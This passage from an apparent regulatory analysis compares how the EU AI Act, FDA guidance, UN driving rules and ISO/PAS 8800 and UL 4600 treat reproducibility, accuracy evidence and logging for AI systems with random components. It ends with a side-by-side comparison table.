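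The article also requires developers to state the system's accuracy and the measures used in the instructions for use, but it sets no confidence level or minimum sample size. A developer of a random component should say whether the stated accuracy describes a single answer or a vote over many answers, since the two can differ considerably.

Under Annex IV, the developer's technical documentation must describe how it built the system, the training methods and data, the computing resources, and the testing procedures and measures, and must include signed and dated test reports. The annex does not mention seeds or require anyone to repeat the training. Like the FDA's draft, it calls for a description of the process, but it does not include the FDA's test that another practitioner could produce an equivalent model.

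Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. It doesn't mention random number generators, but recording the generator's state would be a sensible way to meet the article's purpose.

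Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems used in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Developers should therefore take the dates from the amended Act, not the 2024 version.

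One reason for the proposed delay was the lack of harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, but the first one, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until that October. Standards on accuracy and robustness matter more for randomised components, because they could define "consistently" in measurable terms.

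### The regimes side by side

The table matches each text to the closest of the four views. These matches are interpretations, since none of the texts was written to choose between the views.

| Regime | Training | Outputs | Statistical evidence | Records | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | Description sufficient for an equivalent model | Repeated measurements where appropriate | 95% confidence intervals against set goals | Device version or state in studies | Frozen model |
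| FDA change control plans | Retraining by an approved protocol | Each version meets set criteria | Tests specified in the plan | Changes and test results | Frozen model, renewed at each update |
| FDA paper on generative devices | No proposal on repeating it | May vary, with repeated runs to measure how much | Sample sizes undecided | Monitoring in use | Bounded failure, but with no bound yet |
| UN automated-driving rules | Left to the safety case | Left to the safety case | Credible simulation, track and road tests | Safety-relevant driving data | Open to all four |
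| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Developer justifies its process | Developer justifies any variation | Developer chooses and defends it | Evidence for the safety case | Open to all four |
| EU AI Act | Description of methods and data | Consistent levels of accuracy and robustness | Stated accuracy, with no set confidence level | Automatic event logs | Frozen model, with room for randomness |
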